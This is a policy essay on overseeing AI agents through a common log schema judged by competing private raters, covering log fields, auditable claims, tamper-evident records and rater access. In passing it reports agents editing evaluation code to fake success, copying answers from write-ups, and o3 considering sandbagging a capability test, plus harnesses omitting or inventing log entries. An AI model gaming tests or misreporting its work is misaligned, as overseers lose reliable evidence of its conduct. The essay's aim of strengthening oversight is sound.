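# A public evidence standard and a private rating market for AI agents

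## Two ways to judge an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps. A user gives it a fairly general instruction, and the agent forms a plan and acts on it. Typical actions include sending an email, executing a contract, setting up a website and running computer code (Hadfield, 2026, *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*). The developer builds the model or the agent, and the operator deploys it. The same firm may do both.

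An agent that can make payments or delete files can do damage, so its operator's customers and insurers, as well as the state, have reason to want an outside judgement of how it behaves. A government can arrange this in two ways. In the first, a public authority examines agents by its own method and issues a single official grade, called a regulator score. In the second, the law fixes what every agent must log, and competing private bodies, called raters, judge the logs and issue their own grades. The second is called the split design because it separates the evidence from the judgement.

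### What a log holds and a pass mark leaves out

A log is the stored record of what an agent received, what it did, under whose permission and with what result. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a log into inputs, execution and outputs. For an agent that answers an airline's refund requests by chat, the inputs are the customer's message, the refund policy, the list of tools the agent may use and any standing instructions from the company that supplies the model. During execution, the model repeatedly writes messages or calls tools, such as one that looks up a booking, and uses the answer or error it gets back in its next step. This continues until the model finishes or reaches a limit, which takes a few steps for some agents and thousands for others. The outputs are the final result and, in a test, the grading. Even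 the inputs can be hard to reconstruct, because several parties each supply part of what the agent sees.

Most tests of agents discard nearly all of this and report only whether the final result was right. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which this made agents look better or worse than they were. Some coding agents fixed a bug by finding the repair in the project's later history, and others altered the evaluation code so that it reported success. In other cases, faulty tools caused half or more of the failures, so those failures reveal little about the agent. A fail grade also doesn't distinguish an agent that made a small syntax error from one that deleted an entire branch of a codebase.

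Their worked case is τ-Bench Airline, a test from the company Sierra in which agents serve simulated customers under a written policy. The usual score, pass^5, estimates the chance that an agent succeeds in all of five independent attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. (For a task with *c* successes in *n* recorded attempts, the estimate is the number of ways to pick five successes divided by the number of ways to pick any five attempts.) Kirgis and colleagues went through the logs of 13 models and found that 25 of the 50 tasks were defective. Nine had official answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The average score was 40.0% on the sound tasks and 20.8% on the full set.

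They then took 13 of the sound tasks in which the customer presses for an exception, and used a language model to count how often each agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, both old models by now, had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. Thirteen tasks are too few to estimate that ratio precisely, but an airline choosing between the two by their published scores would not have seen the difference.

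But logs alone do not settle such questions, because somebody has to decide what counts as giving way. Kirgis and colleagues recommend a written rubric, which the evaluator refines on some logs and then checks against human labels on others. They also consider the objection that language models grading very long logs will have the same old problems, and reply that spotting a specified behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. That seems right, but it assumes that people agree on which behaviour to look for, and two competent readers of the same log may not.

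### Four steps, and who takes them

Overseeing an agent involves recording what it does, giving somebody access to the record, judging it, and acting on the judgement. Suppose a passenger with a non-refundable $400 ticket asks an airline's AI agent for a refund. The agent refuses twice, then pays on the third request, when the passenger mentions a death in the family. The airline's policy allows bereavement refunds only if the agent sees a supporting document, but the agent never asked for one.

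Under a regulator score, a public authority decides which records it needs, and the airline keeps them. The authority uses its legal powers to get access, and no one else needs to see them. Its staff then apply the official method. If that method counts payments outside policy, the $400 is recorded as a breach, and enough breaches might give the agent a C. The authority publishes the grade and can also order the airline to fix the agent or stop it from handling payments.

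Under the split design, the law sets an evidence standard that specifies which records operators must keep, in what log schema (the agreed list of fields and formats), how they must protect the records and who may see them. The airline records the refund in the same fields as every other operator would. The logs stay confidential, but several raters get access on equal terms. A rater that sells mainly to insurers may treat the refund as a serious lapse, since an agent that yields on the third request will yield to fraudsters too. A rater that writes for passengers may regard it as trivial, and mark down a rival airline's agent for refusing all bereaved passengers. The two raters disagree even though both have read the log correctly. An insurer that relies on the first grade might raise the airline's premium, while a travel site that relies on the second recommends its agent. A regulator might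 demand a minimum grade from either rater or use the logs for its own enforcement.

Both designs depend heavily on the recording step. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) points out that a log can be provably unaltered and still fail to establish any particular legal fact. If the airline's log contains only the entry "refund approved", no reader can tell whether a supervisor or the agent approved it, and neither design can reach a judgment. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) argues that before anyone can check a claim such as "a person approves every large refund", the claim must name the policy it refers to, its scope, the records that would settle it and who writes those records. European law already requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events, but it does not specify which records settle which claim. Someone therefore has to draft an evidence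 rule, which is a separate job from judging.

*Auditable Claims* also calls for the decision rule to be fixed before any verdict. A regulator's score meets that condition if the regulator publishes its method. In the split design, the law sets no decision rule, so the condition is met only if each rater commits to its own rule in advance.

Either design would be a large change from present practice. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write that the leading developers largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what the public hears about it.

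### The nearest proposal: regulatory markets

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* lists several alternatives: audits of particular uses, certification by private assessors, a single independent testing body, a government body that approves systems before release, and outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. Of the developed proposals, the regulatory market is closest to the split design. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, first circulated it in December 2019. Anthropic would presumably be regulated under it.

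The latest full version is Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2026). They start from two complaints. The first, which they call the technical deficit, is that legislatures cannot turn words like "fair" or "robust" into technical requirements nearly as fast as the industry moves. The second, which they call the democratic deficit, is that when industry standards bodies fill the gap, private actors make political choices that voters cannot influence.

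Their remedy involves government, private regulators, and the firms they regulate. Government sets the outcome it wants, either as a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or as a principle, such as no unjustified disparate impact in hiring. It then licenses several private regulators, each of which must show that its methods achieve the outcome. Every firm in the field must hire one of these regulators but may switch to another. The regulator translates the outcome into concrete requirements, monitors the firm, and can fine it where government has authorized fines. Regulators compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they serve the public goal, because their licences require all of them to meet it. Government audits their results and can suspend or revoke the licence of any regulator that falls short.

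Hadfield and Clark illustrate the idea with red-teaming for biological weapons risk, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Government would announce a date by which developers of the most advanced models must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. An expert group would decide which companies to license, at first on the broad principle that their work must warrant high confidence that a model does not help non-state actors produce certain toxins. The group would define "high confidence" more precisely as it gained experience.

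The scheme depends on a choice between several regulators. Hadfield contrasts it with FINRA, the private body that regulates American securities brokers under a government agency's supervision and has no competitor. Much of what the scheme needs does not exist yet. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* reports on a 2024 workshop where 33 experts discussed what was missing: clear goals and technical expertise inside government, licensing and insurance for the private regulators, and pilot projects.

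Regulatory markets set the criteria for success in public and let each private regulator decide what evidence to use, whereas the split design standardizes the evidence and leaves the criteria to the raters. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators checking whether facial recognition works equally well across demographic groups. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on samples of the system in operation, and one convenes jury-like panels. A company that has satisfied a training-data auditor has produced little that a panel could use, and an outsider could hardly compare the two findings. In the split design, all seven would start from the same records but could disagree about what equal treatment means.

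Hadfield and Clark's scheme also differs from a rating market in two smaller ways. A private regulator governs the firm that hires it, whereas a rater only publishes an opinion. A firm also needs only one regulator per market, so nothing in the scheme produces a second opinion. The closest thing to a common record is Hadfield's suggestion that data should be portable, which is meant to let firms change regulators easily.

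No published work seems to propose this exact split, but several propose part of it. O'Reilly's *You Can’t Regulate What You Don’t Understand* calls for an AI equivalent of GAAP, the accounting rules that American public companies follow, with an independent standards body, public enforcers and a profession of auditors. This is close to the public half of the split, but O'Reilly's auditors check the accuracy of companies' disclosures rather than compete to grade their products. The AI Disclosures Project (2025), which O'Reilly co-directs, traces its origins to the same model from finance. Kirgis and colleagues ask for interoperable log formats and controlled access for independent evaluators, though more as research practice than as law.

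Kalkar and colleagues write about independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that government licenses or approves to assess whether an AI system meets set criteria for safety and risk. Several American states have begun to write IVOs into law. Kalkar and colleagues include operational logs in the evidence an IVO needs. But under their plan, each IVO would specify the information it wants for each evaluation, subject to approval by an oversight body. It would also test against requirements set by others. In this they agree with Hadfield and Clark.

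### The case for each

The first argument for the split design is comparability. If every operator fills in the same fields, a rater can compare one airline's agent with another's, and outsiders can check whether raters reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that measure for auditors of AI companies. It also observes that traditional standards change over years while AI capabilities change within months. A rater can revise its rubric as soon as agents gain a new ability, without waiting for official rule-making, and can apply the new rubric to old logs. Where informed people disagree, as they do about the bereaved passenger, publishing several grades may be more honest than publishing one. The design's weak point is the log schema. It is itself a public standard and may change as slowly as any other, and raters cannot find information in a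 log that the schema never required anyone to record.

The argument for a regulator score is mostly about accountability. The rated firm neither chooses nor pays the regulator, so the regulator loses no business by being harsh, and a legislature or court can hold it to account. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, concludes from financial history that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Hadfield and Clark, who favour private regulators, also cite the credit rating agencies of 2008 as a warning, since those agencies were protected from liability and had no formal government overseer. The democratic deficit they describe is a bigger problem for the split design than for their own, because the split design lets private raters decide what good conduct is. An official method can also be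 precise. Hadfield and Clark report that China's 2024 standard for generative AI requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer, though nobody yet knows how this affects quality or cost. Hadfield replies that public regulators can also be captured, through campaign money, jobs in industry and lack of information, and that private ones are probably no worse. This reply is a conjecture about incentives, and it assumes that the government is able and willing to revoke a private regulator's licence.

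### Precedents

Other fields divided these jobs long ago. Bonds come nearest to the split design, with public disclosure rules and competing private judges.

| Field | Who sets the evidence rule | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | A standards body, with a public regulator behind it | Private auditors, hired by the company, on whether the accounts follow the rules |
| Bonds | Public regulators, for what issuers must disclose; rating agencies may ask for more | Competing private rating agencies |
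| Company sustainability ratings | Largely each rater for itself | Competing private raters |
| Car crash tests | Government for its own tests; private testers for theirs | Whoever runs the test |

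## What a common log format has to record

Under the split design, every rater works from the same records, so anything the records leave out is missing from every grade. The bereaved passenger's $400 refund illustrates which fields a log schema needs. The table lists them, with an invented entry for each.

| Field | Entry for the refund | What a rater cannot tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and model version | Refund agent 3.2 and the exact model release behind it | Whether the agent that earned the grade is the one now in service |
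| Instructions | The refund policy in force, the airline's standing instructions, the passenger's messages | Whether the agent broke a rule or followed one |
| Tool definitions | A refund tool that accepts a booking, an amount and a card | Whether the agent had a safer option |
| Action with its arguments | Refund, with the booking number, $400 and the card | How much money moved, and to whom |
| Permission | A supervisor's approval, or a limit below which the agent may pay alone | Who authorized the payment, and what exactly they authorized |
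| Result | The payment system accepted the refund | Whether the attempt had any effect |
| Time | The moment of each message, approval and payment | Whether approval came before the payment or after it |
| Linking identifier | One number that appears in both the agent's log and the payment system's | Whether two entries describe one payment or two |

The version field has to cover an agent's model, its tools and the controls around it, because its conduct depends on all three. One such control is a gate that holds large payments until a supervisor approves them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* asks for identifiers for the model, its tool definitions and each control, so that a checker can compare them with the documented versions. It notes that a draft documentation template from NIST, the US standards agency, covers only datasets and models and has no field for such a gate. An airline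 could therefore switch off its gate without making its completed template inaccurate.

Gaps in a log can make an agent look better or worse than it is. Kirgis and colleagues measured how often customers talked airline agents into improper refunds. Under their rubric, the language model acting as judge was to record no violation if it found no explicit policy that applied to the request, so an operator whose logs lacked the policy text would do very well. Missing tool information can make an agent look worse. In one of the test's defective tasks, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed the price but not the cabin, and a rater who saw only the outcome would have blamed the agent.

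### When a claim can be checked

A log with all eight fields can settle a question only once someone states what the log is meant to establish. *Auditable Claims* calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed to settle the claim, and the decision rule. The records must be obtainable, and the claim must name who writes each of them. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable, whatever the logs contain, because it specifies none of these things. The definition adapts a step from professional assurance work, where practitioners check whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence will be available before they accept a job.

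A checker can return three verdicts on a claim that every action of some kind meets a policy. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that at least one action within its scope violated the policy. It is *supported* if every such action conforms and there is evidence that the records capture all of them. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the checker names the missing record.

A hypothetical case shows how the verdicts work. A law firm has an agent that reads one folder of documents, summarizes them and emails them out. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". This claim specifies no policy, period or record, so it must first be rewritten as "every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in ...". Under P-7, each such email needs a grant, which is a permission issued by the firm's authorization server. The grant must name the recipient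 and the attachment's hash (a fingerprint that changes if the file does), and a signed-in person must have approved the grant before the email went out. The agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway that every external email passes through keep the relevant records.

The case then varies the evidence, in five states:

- **State A.** The checker has only the agent's configuration. It allows email to any domain and includes an approval step. The March claim is undecidable, because a configuration contains no record of what the agent sent.
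- **State B.** The agent's log for one email names a grant. The server's log has a user approving that grant at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and hash, and the gateway's log has the delivery at 10:02:15. This email met the policy. The March claim still needs a match for every other delivery.
- **State C.** Another email went to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window but names no grant, and the server's log, which is complete for the period, has none that fits. The March claim is contradicted.
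- **State D.** The agent's log for a third email has neither a grant nor a linking identifier, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. A grant may have existed, so calling this a violation would be a mistake. The email is undecidable, and the lost log is a separate finding about record-keeping.
- **State E.** The agent's log carries a valid signature and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. This email is undecidable too, until some other record shows who sent it.

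The verdict in State C depends on the permission field. The agent itself records a click in its own window, whereas a grant of permission is stored in a system that the agent does not write to. The verdict doesn't show whether the user wanted the email sent or who is legally responsible.

### Why one exception is enough

The claim is that every email in scope met the policy, so one email in scope that violated the policy disproves it. After State C, no further record could make the March claim true, provided that the delivery is authentic and the grant log is complete.

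Showing that a claim is supported is harder, as *Auditable Claims* proves by comparing two possible histories. In one, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. In the other, it also sends *c* without a grant and leaves *c* out of its log. The log lists *a* and *b* in both histories, so any rule that reads only this log must return the same verdict in both. That verdict can't be "supported", which is wrong if the agent sent *c*, or "contradicted", which is wrong if it didn't, so it must be "undecidable". A checker can decide the claim only with a record that would have shown *c*, such as the gateway's. The schema therefore has to specify who writes each record as well as what goes in it. The linking identifier lets a checker match entries from different writers.

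The proof assumes that the independent writers are accurate and that the agent's side may omit actions but never invents them. In the email case, the independent writers are other teams at the same firm, and an outside rater might reasonably want more independence. Some policies also can't be checked with any set of log fields. For example, somebody has to read an email to judge whether it "discloses no identifying information". The method has not yet been tested on real logs.

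A rater who issues grades may not care much about one lapse in a year of good conduct. *Auditable Claims* does not address how to weigh such lapses, or sampling, but the same three verdicts can yield a violation rate. Suppose the gateway shows 1,000 emails in scope, of which 990 match a valid grant, 2 certainly had none and 8 fall in the lost hour. The violation rate is then between 2 and 10 in 1,000. In general, with *N* actions, *v* known violations and *u* unresolved cases, it lies between *v*/*N* and (*v* + *u*)/*N*. One rater might grade on the lower figure, while another might use the higher to give operators a reason to keep better records. This is a matter of judgement, and the law need not prescribe either choice. But both raters need to know *N*, which the agent's own log may understate.

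### What logs add to a test score

Raters will also use logs from tests that they or the developers run before an agent goes into service. Kirgis and colleagues sort the errors that such logs expose into three threats to a score's validity.

A score lacks *internal validity* when it misrepresents what the agent can do. Cybersecurity agents have found the answers to their exercises in online write-ups, which inflates their scores. Errors that lower scores are also common. A scoring bug made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look 16% worse than it was on one set of tasks, and researchers at the non-profit Transluce raised results on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing software packages.

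*External validity* is at risk when an agent's ability is real but doesn't carry over to ordinary use. Project maintainers would not have accepted about half of the bug fixes that passed one popular coding test. Results can also depend on how much text the agent is allowed to process. On one set of cyberattack exercises, performance kept rising up to 50 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so a test with a small token budget may be a poor guide to how an agent performs with a large one.

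The third threat, to *safety evaluation*, is that a good score can conceal harmful conduct. Customer service agents have refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. OpenAI's older model o3 considered underperforming on a test of its abilities but then answered honestly, so only its written reasoning showed that it had considered this. That is a reason to make written reasoning a ninth field. Developers may resist, since reasoning text can reveal how they train their models.

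The fields a rater needs depend on the threat. The sequence of actions may be enough to show whether an agent took a promising step before failing. To decide whether it cheated, the rater also needs the full instructions, because a shortcut is only cheating if the instructions ruled it out. The tolerable error rate also depends on the threat. A rater looking for deleted databases will get few hits and can check each by hand, so the main danger is missing a deletion. A rater estimating how often a habit causes failure also has to worry about false alarms.

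The airline study already described, which found 25 of 50 tasks defective, shows how such a search works. It covered 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Kirgis and colleagues first looked for tasks where fewer than 5% of attempts succeeded or where the more capable models did relatively worse, since a sound task should rarely produce either pattern. They used what they found to write a rubric. Then they gave two language models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the instructions, the log, the agent's answer and the official answer, and asked whether the agent deserved a pass. Finally, they checked every task themselves.

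The two models caught 23 and 24 of the 25 defective tasks, but they also flagged 12 and 9 sound ones. A team at Amazon had separately reviewed the same 50 tasks and flagged 24. The two human teams disagreed on 9 of the 50. The tasks were short conversations under a written policy, and the reviewers only had to judge whether the test was fair. They would presumably disagree more about whether an agent behaved well.

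### Formats in use and in draft

No existing format asks for all eight fields from every deployed agent. The five most relevant ones serve different purposes.

| Format | Purpose | Status | Main gap for a rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging in any AI system | Final draft in September 2026 | No fixed schema |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging under the EU AI Act | Draft, under approval in September 2026 | Each provider selects the events |
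| IETF agent-authorization draft (AIMS) | Agents' identities and permissions | Working-group draft since September 2026 | Minimum audit fields omit an action's arguments |
| OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions | Monitoring software in operation | In use; still labelled as in development in late 2025 | Messages, arguments and results are optional |
| Inspect log format | Testing models and agents | In use | Covers tests only |

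The international standard is the most general. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft that national standards bodies voted on last winter, says a log entry can include a timestamp, a source identifier, an event code, the data itself and a severity label. But it sets no fixed structure for the logging system, and the data model in its annex is only an example. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German electrical engineering association, lists what the draft requires logs to capture. Most of the list concerns errors, including codes, messages, severity, retries, fallbacks and recovery steps, and the rest covers times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. These records would help an engineer whose system has crashed, but an improper refund that goes through smoothly produces no error, and VDE's list doesn't include the permission behind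 an action.

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes how the European standard builds on the international one. ISO supplies the technical specification, and the European text ties it to the AI Act so that firms following it can be presumed to comply. Under CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the May 2026 draft of that text, the provider (roughly, the developer) decides how traceable the system must be based on the harms it might cause. If a possible harm is irreversible, for example, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. The draft defines a system as traceable if an authority or the provider can verify from the logs that it ran as the version on the market and within its intended purpose. The definition does not mention outside raters, who would want to know much more.

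Permission gets most attention at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet protocols. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how existing identity and access standards can apply to agents, without defining new protocols. An IETF working group adopted the draft and in September 2026 replaced it with a successor known as AIMS. AIMS says that a confirmation in the agent's interface is not itself an authorization, and this distinction decides State C. However, *Auditable Claims* points out that AIMS's seven minimum audit fields include the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect. A log that met only this minimum could record emails to the client's lawyer and to a newspaper identically. AIMS also leaves each operator to write its own policy and, as a working draft, is not binding.

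Two other drafts submitted to the IETF are meant to fill such gaps. One, on audit architecture, notes that current audit records often capture isolated events without showing who delegated the task, what the user intended or how permissions changed, and proposes that systems pass this context to one another (IETF). The other, *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), specifies a record format with mandatory fields for the agent's identity, action type, outcome and trust level. It is the closest thing to a ready-made schema, but a single company proposed it.

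Engineers already use the remaining two formats. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, has conventions for generative AI that define fields for the agent, the model and each tool call, along with an identifier for tracing one request through several systems. The late-2025 versions had no field for a person's approval, and they made the fields a rater would most want (instructions, messages, tool arguments and results) optional, partly because those may contain personal data. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for running tests, has a fuller log format that includes the task, the model, the settings, every message and tool call, and the scores. An evaluator can record all of this because it controls the whole test environment, but an airline would have to assemble the same record from its booking database, a payment company and a model supplier, each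 with its own format.

### Does the schema already contain a judgement?

If raters can judge only what the log contains, whoever chooses its fields does part of the judging. A schema that recorded only tool calls would capture the $400 payment, which would satisfy a rater who sells to insurers. But an agent calls no tool when it turns down a bereaved passenger, so the log would omit the refusal, and a rater who writes for passengers could not assess it. The schema would unintentionally favour the insurers' idea of good conduct.

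CEN's current draft defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that does not occur, which is useful because a refusal could then qualify. But it defines harm as injury, damage to health or interference with fundamental rights, and counts property damage only if it can lead to one of those. An airline that loses $400 because a customer persuaded its agent to give a refund has suffered no harm in this sense. The draft gives other reasons for logging, such as helping operators monitor their systems, but a provider who chose events by the risk of harm might well leave refunds out, even if nobody intended the standard to exclude them.

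Judgements can also enter the log through labels. An operator who marks an improper refund as "low severity" has begun to grade it, and a rater who has thousands of entries and reads only the severe ones will never see it. Sharif's trust level carries the same risk. A schema can reduce this risk by requiring the original messages and tool calls, and by keeping any label in a separate field with the name of whoever applied it.

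The objection is also about timing, because lawmakers who fix a schema now would be choosing it before anyone has much experience of rating agents. ISO/IEC concedes that developers and others cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and that this may change later. Even Kirgis and colleagues, who want interoperable formats, see some value in the present variety because it helps the field avoid settling early on a bad format. But if lawmakers wait, nobody can go back and record what agents did in the meantime.

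One reply is to make a small core compulsory, which could be the eight fields above, and let each industry add to it. Airlines might add refusals and the reasons passengers gave, while hospitals would add other fields. NIST's draft template already works this way, since profiles may add fields but may not change the base. But raters can compare two airlines only if both fill in the same extra fields, and an airline with an embarrassing refusal rate will not volunteer to record refusals. Extensions would probably have to be compulsory within an industry, so people would still have to argue about refusals, but they would be people who know the industry.

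The usual way to keep a schema from freezing is to issue dated versions. Every record would list the schema version it follows, every grade would list the versions behind it, and the law would set the date on which each new version takes over. CEN's draft has a section on continually reassessing which events to log, but it leaves this to each provider, so two airlines could revise their lists in different ways. Under a public schema, everyone would have to change together. New versions can't add missing data to old logs, though. If refusals became a required field in 2028, no rater could say whether an airline had treated passengers better or worse in 2027.

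Storing full conversations eases this limit. The airline test was built to score outcomes, and Kirgis and colleagues could count how often agents gave in to pressure only because the complete exchanges had been saved. But full records are expensive and contain a lot of private information, and ISO/IEC warns that logging can slow a system down. *Auditable Claims* recommends that the independent second record keep only the fields the decision rule needs. This protects privacy, but it means the record can be used to answer only the questions people have already thought of. For example, a privacy rule would delete details like a passenger's account of a death in the family, which is needed to judge the $400 refund fairly.

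## Whether the logs are complete, unaltered and open to raters

An airline that wants a good grade for its refund agent also writes and stores the logs that raters will use to grade the agent. A log schema wouldn't stop the airline from changing an entry after a complaint, omitting entries, or choosing which raters see the logs.

Most agent software does little to protect its logs. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 frameworks for building agents. In all of them, only the harness, the program that carries messages between the model and its tools, writes the record. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. The other three kept an append-only log, but the harness wrote that too.

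Logs can also have gaps without dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends three at once, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. The harness dropped replies for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Every entry in such a log is true, but a reader cannot tell from it that anything is missing.

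### Protecting entries from later changes

The basic tool is the hash, the kind of fingerprint that identified attachments in the email case. In a hash chain, each new hash covers both the new entry and the hash before it. Let *e*₁ be the passenger's third request, *e*₂ the $400 payment and *e*₃ the payment system's reply. The log then stores

*h*₁ = H(*e*₁), *h*₂ = H(*e*₂, *h*₁), *h*₃ = H(*e*₃, *h*₂).

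If someone later changes $400 to $40 in *e*₂, the stored *h*₂ no longer matches the entry. The mismatch exposes tampering by an intruder who can edit one entry but can't rebuild the chain. The airline can avoid a mismatch by recalculating *h*₂ and every later hash, which takes only moments.

A digital signature adds a secret key. Only the key's holder can sign an entry, but anyone can check the signature, so a stranger or an agent without the key can't pass off a forged entry as the airline's. But the airline can sign a new version of its own log, and so can a thief who steals the key. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a sealing system for agent records, credits Schneier and Kelsey with an early defence against such a thief. Their method prevents anyone who breaks into a machine from secretly altering entries written before the break-in.

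The airline itself could still rewrite the log undetected unless someone else holds a checkpoint, which is a copy of the latest hash. The airline might send one to a timestamping service every hour. The hash reveals nothing useful about the passenger, but if the airline later rewrites earlier entries, the log's hash will no longer match the service's copy. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log inside the operator's own systems still leaves everyone trusting the operator. Checkpoints matter even more with several raters, because they stop an airline from showing one history to a lenient rater and another to a strict one. Many systems also arrange the hashes in a tree, so a rater can confirm that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries by checking about 20 hashes.

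With hourly checkpoints, the airline has up to an hour to falsify an entry before the first checkpoint covers it. Attested hardware closes that gap. The agent runs in a sealed area of a processor, and the chip signs a report containing the hash of the exact code and settings loaded there. The key that signs log entries belongs to that sealed area, so the airline can't use it to sign an invented entry. A rater compares the chip's report with the published hash of the code, confirms that the key belongs to that report, and then checks the entry's signature and the checkpoint. This fails if an attacker breaks the chip's security. Attestation also proves only that a harness is a genuine copy of the published code, which may itself have faults, such as dropping refused replies.

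### Four grades of evidence

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) ranks these defences from 0 to 3 by the strongest adversary that a record can withstand.

| Grade | Kind of record | Tampering it exposes | Tampering it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | None | All |
| 1 | Logs under the control of the operator or supplier | Edits by the agent | Edits by the operator, host or supplier |
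| 2 | Signed entries with checkpoints held by an outside witness | Later edits by any of these parties | Entries that were false when first committed |
| 3 | Records produced on attested hardware | Fabrication before the first checkpoint too | A compromise of the hardware's own security |

An audit gets the grade of the weakest record that its opinion depends on. If the opinion depends on an approval log that the airline could rewrite, a well-sealed payment log doesn't raise the grade.

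Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest a minimum of grade 1 for low-risk uses, 2 for high-risk and 3 for safety-critical ones, but they treat these thresholds as placeholders until someone measures how much each grade helps. In their numerical model, which uses assumed values, grade 3 had no advantage over grade 2 until they added fabricated records to the list of faults. Grade 2 looks like a reasonable legal minimum for a refund agent. It needs only signatures and an outside witness, whereas the technology for verifying a frontier model's computations at scale isn't ready for production. Even grade 2 would go beyond the EU AI Act, whose logging article doesn't require logs to be tamper-evident.

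### A perfect record of part of a response

A record can earn grade 3 and still be misleading. Suppose a program reads at most 8,388,608 bytes of a response, and the response is longer. The program hashes what it read, signs the hash and lodges it with a witness. Every check succeeds, but the record is evidence about only the first part of the response. Ghanem and Al-Bander take this example from a verification provider that assessed its own records. The provider had to exclude 82 of 3,413 public addresses because it might have read their responses only in part, and 74 of the 82 had returned exactly the maximum number of bytes.

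They propose a declaration of scope, separate from the grade. Each important record must state whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what it left out and why. Without this declaration, an auditor may draw conclusions only about the part observed. An airline might declare that its log covers all web chats in March, leaves out phone calls because another system handles them, and is missing 40 minutes on the 9th because of an outage. A rater would then know not to grade the phone service.

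A declaration helps with honest gaps. But an airline that deletes its worst conversations before logging them can also declare that it deleted nothing.

### A record the agent does not write

No seal on a log solves the problem of omitted entries. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives a proof about omitted emails that still holds if the agent's log is signed and an outsider holds its checkpoints, because the seals on the remaining entries still verify.

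A checker has to compare the log, in both directions, with a record that the agent doesn't write. For refunds, the checker looks in the agent's log for each payment the payment company recorded, which exposes omissions, and then looks in the payment company's records for each payment the agent logged, which exposes invented payments. Financial auditors do much the same when they trace a third party's confirmations into a company's books. *Auditable Claims* recommends naming a second party to keep such a record for every class of consequential action.

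Dai and colleagues tested how much a second writer helps. They gave a coding harness called aider a hash chain and made it falsify its record as it ran. In 14 runs aider left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never wrote. The chain still verified in all 28 runs, but a short program exposed every falsification by comparing the harness's record with a ledger kept outside the harness. One side of the ledger logged every message to and from the model, and the other logged every process started and every file changed.

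For a harder test, they fixed the program's rules in advance, collected 84 new records from runs with GPT-5.5, and altered copies of 66 of them. The program caught 64 of the alterations. On the 84 originals, its check for inventions raised no false alarms, and its check for omissions correctly flagged 15 records in which SWE-agent had dropped tool calls. Careful reading was less effective. On an earlier set of 115 altered records, Claude Sonnet 5 caught 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, caught 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

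A harness can also give the model false information, for instance by reporting that a failed test passed. The message side of the ledger then contains the same false report. In this experiment, the process side recorded how the test really ended, which exposed the false report in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. The ledger misses some information, such as the content of a run's last tool output, and the tests covered only coding tasks of up to seven minutes. It also depends on an honest operator, since an airline that ran its own ledger could rewrite that too. The model's supplier offers a partial check because it stores its own copy of every call. All 708 copies that Dai and colleagues retrieved matched their ledger exactly.

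For an airline, these copies could help raters check refunds that the agent refused. A payment company has no record of those refusals, but they passed through the model supplier's systems. This check works only if the supplier and the operator are different firms, and a supplier that wants its model to look good isn't impartial.

### Who gets to read the logs

A complete and well-protected log is useless to a rater who can't read it. Operators can publish their logs, let approved raters read them under confidentiality rules (secure review), or release only a summary.

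| Form of access | Who can check a grade | Privacy | Trade secrets | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Anyone | Exposes customers' words and payments | Shows competitors how the agent works | Teaches attackers which tricks succeed |
| Secure review | Approved raters | Depends on each rater's care | Raters may also work for competitors | Each rater becomes a target |
| Summary | Nobody, without the underlying records | Low risk | Low risk | Low risk |

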